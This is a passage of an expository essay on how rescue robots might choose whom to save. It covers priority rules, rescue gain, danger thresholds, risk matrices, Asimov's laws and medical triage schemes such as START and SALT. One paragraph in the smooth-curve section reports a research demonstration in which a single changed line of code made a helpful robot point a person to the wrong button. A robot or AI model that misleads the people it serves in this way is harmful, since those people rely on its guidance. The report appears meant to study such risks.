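# Choosing whom to rescue: priority rules, danger levels and tie-breaking for artificial rescuers

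## The rescue choice and the terms used to describe it

A rescue choice arises when several people are in danger and the rescuer lacks the time or capacity to help them all. Lifeguards, ambulance crews and mountain rescuers have long faced such choices. Engineers who build robots to work near people now have to consider them too, because a robot that can rescue one person may one day find two in danger. A priority rule determines which endangered person or group the rescuer helps first. One example is "go to whoever is most likely to die". Its medical counterpart is "sickest first", which *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict* lists among the principles for sharing out scarce treatment. Another priority rule, "save as many as possible", can lead the same rescuer to help different people first.

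### When only one can live, and when the order decides

Sometimes a rescuer can save only one person. For example, two swimmers may be drowning at opposite ends of a bay, too far apart for a boat to reach both in time. If both have the same chance of being saved, the rescuer's choice affects which of them lives but not how many survive.

In other emergencies the rescuer reaches everybody eventually, and the order affects how many are still alive by then. Genswein, Macias and colleagues (2022), in *AvaLife*, a rescue protocol for avalanches, simulated this for two people under the snow and too few rescuers to dig for both at once. The rescuers dig out both people in every run, but they either dig straight away for the first person they find or, if that person lies deep, look for the second before digging. Digging takes up most of the time. In field tests rescuers cleared about 13 cm of hard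 debris a minute, so reaching a person three metres down takes about 23 minutes, while everyone still under the snow loses 2 to 3% of their survival chances each minute. In the fastest scenario, with hard debris, an average of 0.53 out of two people survived when rescuers dug first for someone at three metres, compared with 1.01 when they postponed digging for anyone deeper than 1.5 metres.

These numbers come from a model, and Genswein and colleagues acknowledge that few real rescues have used the protocol. They also call their depth threshold the only ethically defensible solution, but a simulation cannot establish that. The person buried three metres deep loses some chance of survival so that the expected number of survivors rises. Whether a rescuer may impose that loss is a moral question that accurate figures would not settle.

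Capacity matters as much as time. In *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*, Mills, Argon and Ziya object that START, the most widely used scheme for sorting mass casualties into classes, fixes the order of the classes in advance without explicitly considering the available resources or how survival chances change with time.

### Severity, probability, urgency and rescue gain

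Severity is how bad the harm will be if it happens. Probability of harm is how likely it is to happen if nobody steps in. Urgency is how little time is left in which a rescue can still succeed. Rescue gain is how much a rescue attempt lowers a person's chance of dying or of serious harm. Where the harm is death, it is a subtraction:

rescue gain = chance of death if left − chance of death if rescue is attempted

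Severity, probability and urgency describe the danger a person is in, while rescue gain describes what the rescuer can do about it. People tend not to distinguish the four in ordinary speech. In many emergencies all four rise and fall together, but one can change without the others.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). This is convenient for regulation, but a combined figure can hide a difference that matters to a rescuer. A man who will almost certainly break his wrist and a woman with a small chance of drowning might get similar scores. Clarke (1993) raised this comparison between a likely lesser harm and an unlikely graver one in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, which studies Isaac Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments in engineering. He found that the stories are inconsistent about it.

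Severity and urgency are also different. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* (Solberg, Barra and colleagues, 2023) discusses how severity relates to urgency and to need, and so treats them as distinct ideas. A man on a roof may face certain death from a flood that will take three hours to reach him. Someone whose hand is in a closing sluice gate faces a much smaller harm, but a rescuer has only seconds to prevent it. The rescuer can help that person first and still reach the man on the roof in time.

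In an avalanche, the person more likely to be alive can also be the one who needs rescue more urgently. *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients* (Strapazzon, Thomassen and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Swiss survival curve, from 1994. About 93% of people with head and chest under the snow were alive up to 15 minutes after burial. By 35 minutes this had fallen to about 30%, where it stayed roughly level until 90 minutes, when it fell again, to 3%. (A later curve, from four decades of accidents, puts the start of the steep decline at about ten minutes.) So a person buried for 12 minutes is very probably alive, but their chance of survival will soon drop. A person buried for 40 minutes is more likely dead than alive but, if alive, can probably wait a while longer.

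*Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* presents a model that ranks casualties by how long each would survive without intervention. Survival time is often a good measure of urgency, but it can overstate the time available for rescue, because a person may live for some minutes after it is too late to save them.

Rescue gain differs from all of these because it depends on the rescuer as well as on the person in danger. If no available rescuer can free someone, the gain is zero, however great the danger. If a rescuer then gets a cutting tool, the gain may become large, though nothing about the victim has changed.

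### The flooded underpass

In an invented case, a rescue robot arrives at a flooded road underpass where five people are in the water. It has time for one attempt. A, B and C are in separate places. D and E are trapped together, and the robot can reach both in the same attempt. Death is the only harm and the time limit is the same for everyone, so severity and urgency are equal. The robot has correct estimates of each person's chance of dying.

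| Person | Chance of death if left | Chance of death if rescue is attempted | Rescue gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the rule "most endangered first", the robot goes to A, who will probably die anyway. Under "greatest gain to one person", it goes to B. Under "greatest total gain", it goes to D and E, because their gains of 0.3 each add up to 0.6, although each would gain less than B.

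The comparison comes out the same in expected deaths. If the robot does nothing, the chances in the second column add up to 3.0 expected deaths. Attempting to rescue A lowers this to 2.9, C to 2.75, B to 2.5, and D and E together to 2.4. Over a hundred identical floods, a robot that always went to A would prevent about ten deaths, and one that always went to D and E would prevent about sixty.

None of the three rules sends the robot to C, but it would go there under a careless fourth rule that judged it by how many of the people it goes to are alive afterwards. C has a 95% chance of survival after an attempt, against 90% for B. But C had a 70% chance of surviving without the robot, so the attempt adds only 25 percentage points. Medical guidance is sometimes worded in a way that could lead to this mistake. Strapazzon and colleagues, for instance, advise rescuers with too many casualties to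 put more emphasis on the patients most likely to survive. People buried deep in an avalanche rarely get out unaided, so their chance of surviving if rescued is nearly the same as the rescue gain. At the underpass the two differ, so the robot needs both columns of the table.

### Claims, and ways of combining criteria

Moral philosophers describe such cases in terms of claims. A claim is what a person can demand of a rescuer, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. Voorhoeve (2014) defends a view in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that Tomlin sets out step by step in *On Limited Aggregation*. On this view, a person has a claim to help if and only if their well-being is at stake, so all five people at the underpass have one. It is less clear whose claim is strongest. A is in the most danger but stands to lose less than B if passed over, because rescue would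 raise A's chance of living by only one in ten and B's by five in ten.

Aggregation means adding together different people's claims or harms to compare groups. D and E take priority over B only if the robot aggregates, and philosophers disagree about whether a rescuer should.

A designer who uses more than one criterion also has to say how they combine. Strict precedence, also called lexical order, ranks by one criterion first and uses the next only when options tie on the first. With danger first and gain second, A stays at the top whatever the gains are, and gain matters only among B, D and E, who each have a 0.6 chance of death. A weighted sum multiplies the score on each criterion by a weight and adds the results. If the designer scores people one at a time and weights danger and gain at one half each, B gets 0.55 and A gets 0.50, because B's larger gain outweighs A's greater danger.

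Bremner, Dennis and colleagues first used a mathematical function that turned the predicted results of each action into a single number, which was quick to compute and easy to tune. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, they replaced it with a strict order of precedence, written as a chain of if-then-else statements. They made the change because people found it hard to follow how a single number led to a decision, and because such numbers made it difficult to prove by formal methods what the robot would do.

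### Why a machine needs its rule beforehand

A human rescuer can arrive at the underpass without a rule and still choose on the spot, though perhaps poorly. She can call out to the people in the water, see that B is tiring faster than she thought, change her mind halfway and explain herself afterwards. A programmed robot computes its next action from its instructions and measurements. If its designers never considered two people in danger at once, some other part of the program will determine whom it rescues. In the programming library that Bremner and colleagues wrote for their robot, for example, the program runs the first applicable rule in the list, so the order in which somebody typed the rules can set the priority without anyone having intended it.

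Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known rules for robots, have this gap. He introduced them in the 1942 story "Runaround", and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) still includes them among its hand-written sets of principles for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Suppose only A and B are in the water, and the robot cannot save both. Whether it goes to A, goes to B or stays where it is, it fails to act for at least one of them. The law therefore rules out all three courses and gives no way to rank them. The Second and Third Laws do not help, because they concern obedience and the robot's own survival. Neither does the Zeroth Law, which Asimov added in 1985 and which places humanity as a whole above any individual. One reason Bremner and colleagues give for doubting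 the laws is that they include no way to resolve a conflict within a single law, as when two people are in danger and a robot can save only one.

Clarke pointed out the same deadlock in 1993, for two people in equal danger, and collected the fixes Asimov made in later fiction. Two of them add rules that do not follow from the First Law. In one story the robots "go by numbers", because weighing people's talents or usefulness would take too long for the robot to act. In another, a robot facing two equal harms picks one unpredictably and sticks to it.

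In an early attempt to apply the First Law to real software, *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994), Weld and Etzioni asked how to define harm formally, how a program can avoid causing it without endless computation, how to settle conflicts between the program's goals and the avoidance of harm, and when the program should stop a person from harming herself. None of these questions is about whom to protect when the program cannot protect everyone. The omission has practical effects. When Alan Winfield's team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave a robot a simplified First Law and sent two stand-ins for humans towards a hole, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 trials, according to Gizmodo.

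A more elaborate program can also leave open the choice of whom to rescue, though less visibly. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a consequence engine, a robot component that simulates each possible action and scores what would happen to everyone affected. This engine ranks humans and robots in an order of precedence and adds up the harms within each type, so that the robot harms as few people as possible. The case study does not distinguish between the two humans present. The engine first discards every action except those with the best ethical score, and the robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its own goal. If two rescues tied for the best score, the robot would save whichever person's rescue brought it closer to that goal.

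## Turning danger into levels and thresholds

In the flooded underpass example, the robot had the correct probability of death for each person. Real robots have only measurements such as distance, speed and heading, which are updated many times a second and are always slightly wrong. Before a robot can apply any priority rule, it has to turn these measurements into a danger level, a grade based on how likely, how severe and how near the harm is. A threshold is the value of a measurement at which a person moves from one danger level to the next.

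Alan Winfield and colleagues have published three ways of grading danger: a short list of fixed scores, a smooth curve and a cut-off. Each design uses a consequence engine to simulate the robot's possible actions, so the grade describes a predicted outcome. A person standing still beside a hole may therefore get a safer grade than someone walking towards it from further away.

### Fixed scores for outcomes

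In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) imagine a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. They score a safe outcome 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
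| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the person. In this case, it moves diagonally ahead to the right and bumps into her, at some risk to both of them.

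For this rule, only the order of the scores matters. The robot would act the same way with scores of 0, 1 and 2 as with 0, 4 and 1,000. The sizes matter if a designer adds up scores for several people or multiplies a score by a probability. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, a collision that is certain comes to 4 and a 35% chance of a fall comes to 3.5, so the collision ranks as the greater danger. If a fall scored 20, the same chance of a fall would come to 7 and the order would reverse. The scores also already include some probability, since Winfield and colleagues give 4 to a collision that is "unsafe but probably low-risk" and 10 to a likely fall. They offer both numbers only as illustrations.

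Their actual robots, small wheeled machines called e-pucks, had about thirty possible actions to evaluate every half-second and used a different method. One pull draws the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one draws it towards anybody in danger, but the stronger pull is zero until the simulation predicts imminent harm. The simulation runs ten seconds ahead, in which time the robots that stood in for humans travelled about 0.7 m. This amounts to a threshold, although nobody labelled it as one. A stand-in heading for the hole from 0.8 m away would have had no effect on the rescuer's behaviour until a second or two later.

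### A smooth curve

A curve can give every distance its own score. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) take *d*, the distance in metres between a dangerous spot and the place where the person would end up, and compute a safety score:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − t)))

A score near 1 means the person is safe, and a score near 0 means they are very close to the danger. The parameter *t* is the distance at which the score is one half, and *b* sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. Vanderelst and Winfield used b = 10 and t = 0.25. At a distance of 5 cm, for example, d − t is −0.2, so the exponential is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the score is 1/8.39, or about 0.12.

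| Distance d (m) | b(d − t) | Safety score q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 7.5 | 1.00 |

Moving somebody from 5 cm to 25 cm away adds 0.38 to the score, while moving them from half a metre to a metre adds less than 0.08. The curve therefore works as a gradual threshold, because differences in distance change the score most around 25 cm and hardly at all further out.

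*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) used the same curve in a guessing game. One robot played a person choosing between two buttons on the floor, and *d* was that robot's distance from the wrong button, so losing the game stood in for danger. The assistant robot scored five possible actions and imposed the best one only if its score exceeded the worst score by more than 0.2.

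This condition brings the design closer to measuring rescue gain than danger. A person who will end up on the dangerous spot whatever the robot does scores about 0.08 under every action. The gap between the best and worst actions is then zero, so the robot does not intervene, although the person is in as much danger as this scale can represent. The condition also creates a sharp cutoff. If the worst action would leave the person more than about 39 cm from the dangerous spot, the score is already above 0.8 and no other action can raise it by 0.2, whereas at 38 cm an increase of that size is still possible.

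The 2017 robot also has a hard threshold at 0.75. When the person's score is at or below it, the robot considers only the person's safety. Above it, the robot considers its own safety and any order it has received, and ignores the person's exact distance from the danger. The curve passes 0.75 at about 36 cm, so the person's safety overrides an order if the person would end up 35 cm from the danger, but at 37 cm the robot may follow the order. The robot also compares the best option with the next best, and the 0.2 margin keeps noise from making it switch back and forth.

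Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose *b* and *t* arbitrarily and that other values gave qualitatively similar results. That is believable for an experiment with one person and one dangerous place, where the available actions led to clearly different outcomes. But with two people at 35 and 37 cm, other values might not give similar results.

A score of this kind also doesn't determine how the robot uses it. When Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code in the guessing game so that the robot maximised −q, the previously helpful robot began pointing the player to the wrong button.

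### A cut-off for "good enough"

Bremner and colleagues put the person's distance from danger at the top of their chain of if-then-else statements. In their first four experiments, a robot counted as having met danger if it came within 1 m of a dangerous object. They set the threshold at 1.5 m, which left half a metre for errors in the simulation. When the robot compares two actions, there are three possibilities:

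- If both actions leave the person more than 1.5 m from the danger, they count as equal and the robot moves on to the next criterion.
- If only one of them does, the robot prefers that one.
- If neither does, the robot prefers whichever leaves the person further away, however small the difference.

This follows the paper's prose. The inequalities in its formal definition appear to be reversed, since they would make the robot prefer to leave the person nearer to the danger. The supplement states the rule as the prose does, and the robot behaved that way.

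In the third experiment, a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall, played the human and walked towards the dangerous object. The rescuer could go to either of two objects in the arena or to one of three points on the walker's path. Two of those points kept the walker beyond the threshold, so they tied. The rescuer chose the one that kept itself further from the danger, regardless of which was safer for the walker.

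The threshold also determines when the robot starts looking for a way to rescue someone. Its planner generates interception points only if every action already under consideration would leave the person below the threshold. A person whom the simulation places 1.6 m from the danger never triggers the search.

All these experiments had a single endangered "human". The rule compared different actions for the same person, and Bremner and colleagues did not test it for choosing between two people.

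### Small differences on either side of a threshold

Suppose a designer extends the 1.5 m rule to two people and sends the robot to whoever would otherwise end up closer to the danger. If the robot predicts distances of 1.6 m and 2.9 m, the two people count as equal, despite a difference of 1.3 m. If it predicts 1.49 m and 1.51 m, they fall on different levels because of a 2 cm difference. If it predicts 40 cm and 42 cm, both people are in great danger, and the robot tries to save the one who would be 2 cm closer.

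Few sensors and simulations can predict a walking person's position to within two centimetres. Suppose each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The robot will then put the two people in the wrong order about 39% of the time, and its log will still give a clear reason for the choice, that one person was closer. So the rule can base a choice on a difference too small to detect, even though it discards larger differences that are easy to measure.

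Bremner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to prove formally that the robot's decisions respected its version of Asimov's laws. The checker tried every possible result of each comparison between actions (one leaves the person in more danger, less danger, or the same danger) without testing whether that result was correct. The proof therefore does not address whether 1.5 m is a sensible threshold, or whether the person measured at 40 cm was really at 43 cm.

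Noise determined the outcome in the 2014 experiment in which two stand-ins set off towards the hole from equal distances. The robot saved both in 9% of runs and exactly one in about half. Winfield and colleagues explain that the stand-ins never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the consequence engine sometimes detected one danger first. They chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds.

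A designer might add another threshold at 50 cm, so that people at 40 and 42 cm share a level and another rule decides between them. The same problem then arises for people at 49 and 51 cm. Wider bands leave fewer thresholds for noise to push people across, but they put more people with very different prospects on the same level.

Another remedy is to treat two people as equal whenever their distances differ by less than the likely error. With a tolerance of 5 cm, someone at 40 cm is equal to someone at 44 cm, who is equal to someone at 48 cm, yet the person at 40 cm is in more danger than the one at 48 cm. The robot therefore cannot sort these three people into levels, a problem that fixed bands avoid. In their supplement, Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that their ordering is transitive, meaning that if action P beats Q and Q beats R, then P beats R. The proof requires any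 two options that count as equal to compare in the same way with every other option, and a tolerance breaks that condition.

### False alarms and missed rescues

A threshold can cause false alarms or miss people who need help, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With the half-metre allowance in the Bremner experiments, the robot will sometimes intercept a person who would have stopped safely 1.2 m from the danger. It will also intercept some people who would have come within a metre but whom the simulation wrongly placed at 1.2 m.

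Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, measured missed dangers and false alarms for a simpler grade, danger or no danger. Their robot guesses where a person is heading and simulates the walk, including the possibility that the person does not see an object on the floor. If the simulated walk ends in a collision, the robot looks for a position it could take to make the person change course. In 167 valid runs in a simulator, it missed no real danger, but 20.35% of the runs were false alarms. About four in ten alarms were false (precision 0.61). The robot found an action in only about 85% of the cases where it detected a collision.

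The perfect detection record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published figures imply only about 53 real dangers. A system that misses one danger in twenty could still detect all 53 by luck. Zapata and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to inaccurate body and object sizes in the simulator and to noise in the distance sensor. Better engineering could therefore reduce the false alarms without causing more misses, but somebody would still have to choose between the errors that remain. Zapata and colleagues consider recall, the share of real dangers detected, more vital than precision. They report an F2 score, a standard measure that treats recall as twice as important, but whether it should count twice or ten times as much is a moral question.

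The choice can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in danger, *M* the badness of a missed rescue and *F* the badness of a false alarm. Intervening has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed rescue is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should act at any probability above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at any probability above 1%. Sensors can improve the estimate of *p*, but they can't determine *F* or *M*.

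With one person in the room, *F* is usually small. Zapata and colleagues also tested a real robot with five people, who crossed a room while reading and had a backpack in their path. The robot moved close to the backpack, and the walkers were surprised to varying degrees but carried on to their chair. A false alarm there would have briefly annoyed the walker. With two people and one robot, a false alarm about one person can mean leaving the other to be hurt. *F* then includes a missed rescue, and a threshold tuned for one person will be too low. Zapata and colleagues recognise that the robot would face a dilemma if several people were at risk. They say this calls for a system of values, but they leave the dilemma unsolved.

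Published thresholds have been chosen rather casually. The values in the smooth curve were arbitrary, and for their fifth experiment Bremner and colleagues reduced the danger radius from 1 m to 0.5 m and the threshold from 1.5 m to 1 m so that some additional rules would work in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. With the new rules and thresholds, the robot intercepted the walker much closer to the danger. A person 80 cm from the object would have been in danger in the first four experiments but not in the fifth, though the object was no less dangerous. This is harmless in a demonstration, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds contain part of the robot's ethics. They add that a high threshold for the robot's own distance from danger could make it more inclined to protect itself.

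Designers can also derive thresholds from judgements about cases. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe GenEth, a system by Anderson and Anderson. GenEth scores two actions on each ethical feature, such as privacy or patient safety, and calculates the differences. It then uses professional ethicists' verdicts to learn which combinations of differences favour which action. For instance, a slightly better result on safety might outweigh a much worse one on privacy. The thresholds reflect considered judgements about the trade-off, but they can be no better than the ethicists' verdicts and the range of cases they judged.

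### Grids of probability and severity

Distance works as a measure of danger when there is only one kind of hazard, but it cannot distinguish a shallow ditch from a deep shaft, or a walker who will probably stop from one who will not. Many organisations handle such differences with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side, bands of severity along the other and a grade in each cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the grid as a screening tool that can help decide which issues need treatment first. A robot could grade the danger to each person in the same way, but it might rank people in the wrong order.

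The simplest possible grid has one cut for probability and one for severity, for example at 0.5 for probability and at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 for severity. Somebody above both cuts gets the top grade, somebody above only one gets the middle grade, and somebody below both gets the bottom grade. Expected harm is probability times severity.

| Person | Probability | Severity | Grade | Expected harm |
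|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 10 | Middle | 4.5 |
| Y | 0.55 | 6 | Top | 3.3 |

The robot would go to Y, although X's expected harm is more than a third higher. X's probability falls just below the cut, and X's much greater severity cannot make up for this because the grid records only that both severities are above 5. Someone certain to suffer a harm of 10 would get the same top grade as Y, despite having three times Y's expected harm.

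Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these faults mathematically and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They give identical ratings to very different risks, which he calls range compression, and sometimes rate the smaller risk higher. He adds that different users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. This could easily happen with the small grid, where a user who set the cuts at 0.4 and 7 instead of 0.5 and 5 would give X the top grade and Y the middle one.

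The errors are worst when graver harms are also less likely. Suppose that in some kind of accident the probability of a harm always equals 0.75 minus a tenth of its severity. A person facing a harm of severity 4 has a 0.35 chance of suffering it, which gives the bottom grade and an expected harm of 1.4. A person facing a harm of severity 6 has a 0.15 chance, which gives the middle grade and an expected harm of 0.9. The matrix reverses the order of every pair of people in different grades whose risks fit this formula, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would order about half of those pairs correctly. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks of this sort. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains his argument to project managers, adds that such patterns are quite common. Rescuers may face them too, for example when one person will probably break a wrist and another has a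 small chance of drowning.

Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements built into a risk matrix. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead of matrices. Krisper's advice is persuasive for a robot that already has numerical estimates. A coloured grid may be easier than multiplication for a committee, but it doesn't make the task easier for a computer, and it discards the difference between a severity of 6 and one of 10.

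Multiplying probability by severity makes sense only if a harm of 10 is twice as bad as a harm of 5, and the scores of 4 and 10 for a collision and a fall raised the same difficulty. Also, the matrix "misorders" X and Y only if expected harm is the right standard. A designer who gives strict precedence to probability would send the robot to Y, while one who gives strict precedence to severity would agree with Cox about X. Both still have reason to dislike the grid, because it follows neither principle consistently.

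### Adding the time to harm

None of these grades directly measures how soon the harm will come. A robot can easily estimate this for a moving person by dividing the distance to the danger by the person's speed. Suppose two people are walking towards a hole. One is 2 m away and moving at 1 m/s, so he will reach it in two seconds. The other is 1 m away and moving at 0.2 m/s, so she will reach it in five. A robot that ranked people by time to harm would go to him, even though she is closer to the hole.

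Spare time, the time to harm minus the time the robot needs to reach the person, is a more useful measure of urgency than time to harm alone. If the robot needs three seconds to reach the fast walker, it will arrive after he has fallen, but if it needs four seconds to reach the slow walker, it will have a second to spare.

Bremner and colleagues measure something very similar, which is how long the robot would wait at the interception point before the human arrived. In their fifth experiment, the robot uses this to break ties between options that are otherwise equal. While the human is far from danger, it prefers a longer wait, which protects against errors in the predicted paths. When the human is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because a walking Nao may fall over. The robots of Vanderelst and Winfield and of Zapata and colleagues use spare time as a simple cutoff and discard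 any action that would get them there too late. This is sensible, but it adds another threshold that is sensitive to noise. An error of half a second in the predicted arrival can make the robot discard the only action that could save someone.

If a robot measures danger by dividing the severity of a harm by the seconds remaining, it can choose the wrong person to rescue. Take the man on the roof, who has three hours until the flood reaches him, and the person whose hand will be crushed when the sluice gate closes in ten seconds. If death has a severity of 10 and a crushed hand a severity of 3, the man scores about 0.0009 and the person at the gate scores 0.3. The robot goes to the gate first, which is right if it can reach the roof afterwards. But if its battery will last for only one trip, it saves a hand and leaves the man to drown. The robot therefore has to work out whether it can help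 both people before it lets a short deadline raise anyone's danger level.

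## How emergency medicine grades casualties

Ambulance crews at a major accident have to judge danger with even less information than a robot, since they may have dozens of injured people and less than a minute for each. They use triage, sorting casualties into classes that set the order in which crews treat or move them. Most schemes use some or all of the following classes.

| Class | Usual colour | Condition |
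|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | Life-threatening injury, with a fair chance of survival if treatment comes soon |
| Delayed | Yellow | Serious injury, but treatment can probably wait |
| Minimal, or minor | Green | Small injuries; most of these people can walk |
| Expectant | Grey, sometimes black | Alive, but unlikely to survive with the resources at hand |
| Dead | Black | Not breathing, even after a responder has opened the airway |

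Crews treat immediate casualties first, then delayed, then minimal. Expectant casualties are in more danger than any of these, but they normally wait until crews have treated the immediate cases.

### START, step by step

START stands for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. A hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in the 1980s for responders with little medical training and no equipment. The responder works through five checks and stops at the first one that determines the casualty's class.

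1. Walking: the responder calls on everyone who can walk to go to a meeting point. Those who manage it are minor.
2. Breathing: if a casualty is not breathing, the responder repositions the head to open the airway. Someone who then starts breathing is immediate, and someone who doesn't is dead.
3. Breathing rate: anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. Circulation: anyone without a pulse at the wrist is immediate. In an older version, the responder presses a fingernail and checks whether its colour returns within two seconds, which is hard to see in the dark and unreliable in the cold.
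5. Response to commands: anyone who cannot follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand", is immediate. Everyone left is delayed.

Responders treat almost nothing during these checks, apart from opening airways and stopping heavy bleeding.

In an invented example, two passengers from an overturned coach cannot walk. The woman has a broken thigh. She takes 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand when asked, so the responder grades her delayed. The man has a broken ankle and is panicking. The responder counts eight breaths in 15 seconds, or 32 a minute, grades him immediate and moves on without checking his pulse or his response to commands.

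The man will therefore get treatment first, although the woman is probably in more danger because her broken thigh can cause heavy internal bleeding. Her pulse may already be racing, but START only requires the responder to check that she has one. If the responder had counted seven breaths instead of eight, the man's rate would have been 28 and he would have been classed as delayed too. The robot experiments had the same threshold problem, and here the measured rate can only change in steps of four.

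START also gives very different dangers the same grade, the weakness Cox found in risk matrices. A single failed check puts a casualty in the top class, and further failures do not change the grade. An unconscious woman with no pulse at the wrist gets the same red tag as the man with the broken ankle, and START has no rule for choosing between them.

### What SALT changes

A working group sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed the existing schemes and proposed a replacement called SALT, which stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) describes the proposal.

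Responders sort casualties with two shouted instructions, first asking everyone who can walk to move to a chosen place, then asking the rest to wave or move a limb. They first assess those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, then those who waved, and finally those who walked. The sorting sets only the order of assessment, so someone who walks to the meeting point with a serious chest wound still gets an individual check. Under START, that person would carry a green tag at least until somebody looked again.

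SALT also puts some treatment before grading. The responder stops major bleeding, opens the airway and, if needed, releases trapped air from the chest and injects an antidote. Anyone who still isn't breathing is graded dead. For the others, the responder checks whether the casualty obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse in a limb, is breathing without distress and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. Casualties who pass all four checks are graded minimal or delayed, depending on their injuries.

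If a casualty fails any of the four, the responder has to judge whether the person is likely to survive given the current resources, and tags them immediate if so and expectant if not. A SALT tag can therefore depend on how many surgeons and ambulances are available, whereas a START tag depends only on the casualty's physical condition. Because SALT sets no numerical threshold for this judgment, two responders can look at the same casualty and disagree.

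### The expectant class

With an expectant class, priority rises with danger and then falls once rescue would probably fail, whereas it would rise steadily if crews always treated the most endangered first. Invented figures for four casualties illustrate why. Rescue gain is the benefit of starting treatment now instead of in an hour.

| Casualty | Chance of death if treatment waits | Chance of death if treatment starts now | Rescue gain |
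|---|---|---|---|
| Cut arm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Broken thigh | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chest wound | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Burns over almost the whole body | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The burned casualty is in the most danger but has less to gain from treatment than the one with the broken thigh. Treatment time widens the gap. Suppose the burns would occupy the only surgical team for three hours, in which it could instead treat three people with chest wounds. Even if waiting reduced the average gain for those three to 0.4, treating them would save an expected 1.2 lives, compared with 0.04 for treating the burned casualty.

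A secondary argument for the expectant class is that it makes a hard decision explicit. Without it, exhausted crews would still pass over people they thought hopeless, but inconsistently, and nobody could check the decisions afterwards. It also lets staff know whom to comfort and give pain relief, since people who will not have surgery still need care.

The objection is that crews who use this class abandon the people who are worst off. A man with a 5% chance of survival loses his only hope so that the crew can help people whose prospects are already better. His claim is hard to weigh for the same reason as that of person A in the flooded underpass, who was in the most danger but stood to gain the least from rescue. Hospitals face a similar dispute when they ration ventilators, and the law limits which facts about a patient they may use.

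Another practical worry is that a grade can seem to confirm itself. If a crew leaves somebody untreated because he will probably die, his death then looks like evidence that the crew graded him correctly. Cross and Cicero (2013) avoided this problem in *Head-to-Head Comparison of Disaster Triage Methods in Pediatric, Adult, and Geriatric Patients* by applying several triage methods to about 530,000 records of trauma patients who had received ordinary hospital care. With most of the methods, roughly 10% of the patients who would have had a black tag survived, but with CareFlight 41% did. These patients had full hospital treatment, so fewer of them would have survived a real disaster. Still, the figures suggest that a quick check at the scene gives a black tag to many people who could be saved.

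Defenders of the expectant class reply that it is provisional. Crews are supposed to return and reassess, and an expectant casualty can become immediate without any change in his condition when more ambulances arrive or the immediate cases have left. Reassessment can help someone who will live for another two hours, but it does little for someone who has ten minutes, because he will die before the crew returns. It also depends on somebody going back, which a protocol can easily require but which is hard to do with forty casualties and six responders.

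### The Sacco method

Mills, Argon and Ziya criticise START for fixing the order of the classes without considering resources. The same criticism applies to any scheme in which red always precedes yellow. *Precise Formulation and Evidence-Based Application of Resource-Constrained Triage* (Sacco, Navin and colleagues, 2005) proposes doing without fixed classes and treating triage as an optimisation problem.

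1. The responder scores breathing rate, pulse rate and best movement in response to a command or to pain, each from 0 to 4. The total runs from 0 to 12, and a higher total is better.
2. A formula converts the total into a probability of survival. Sacco and colleagues fitted it to the records of more than 76,000 patients with blunt injuries in Pennsylvania.
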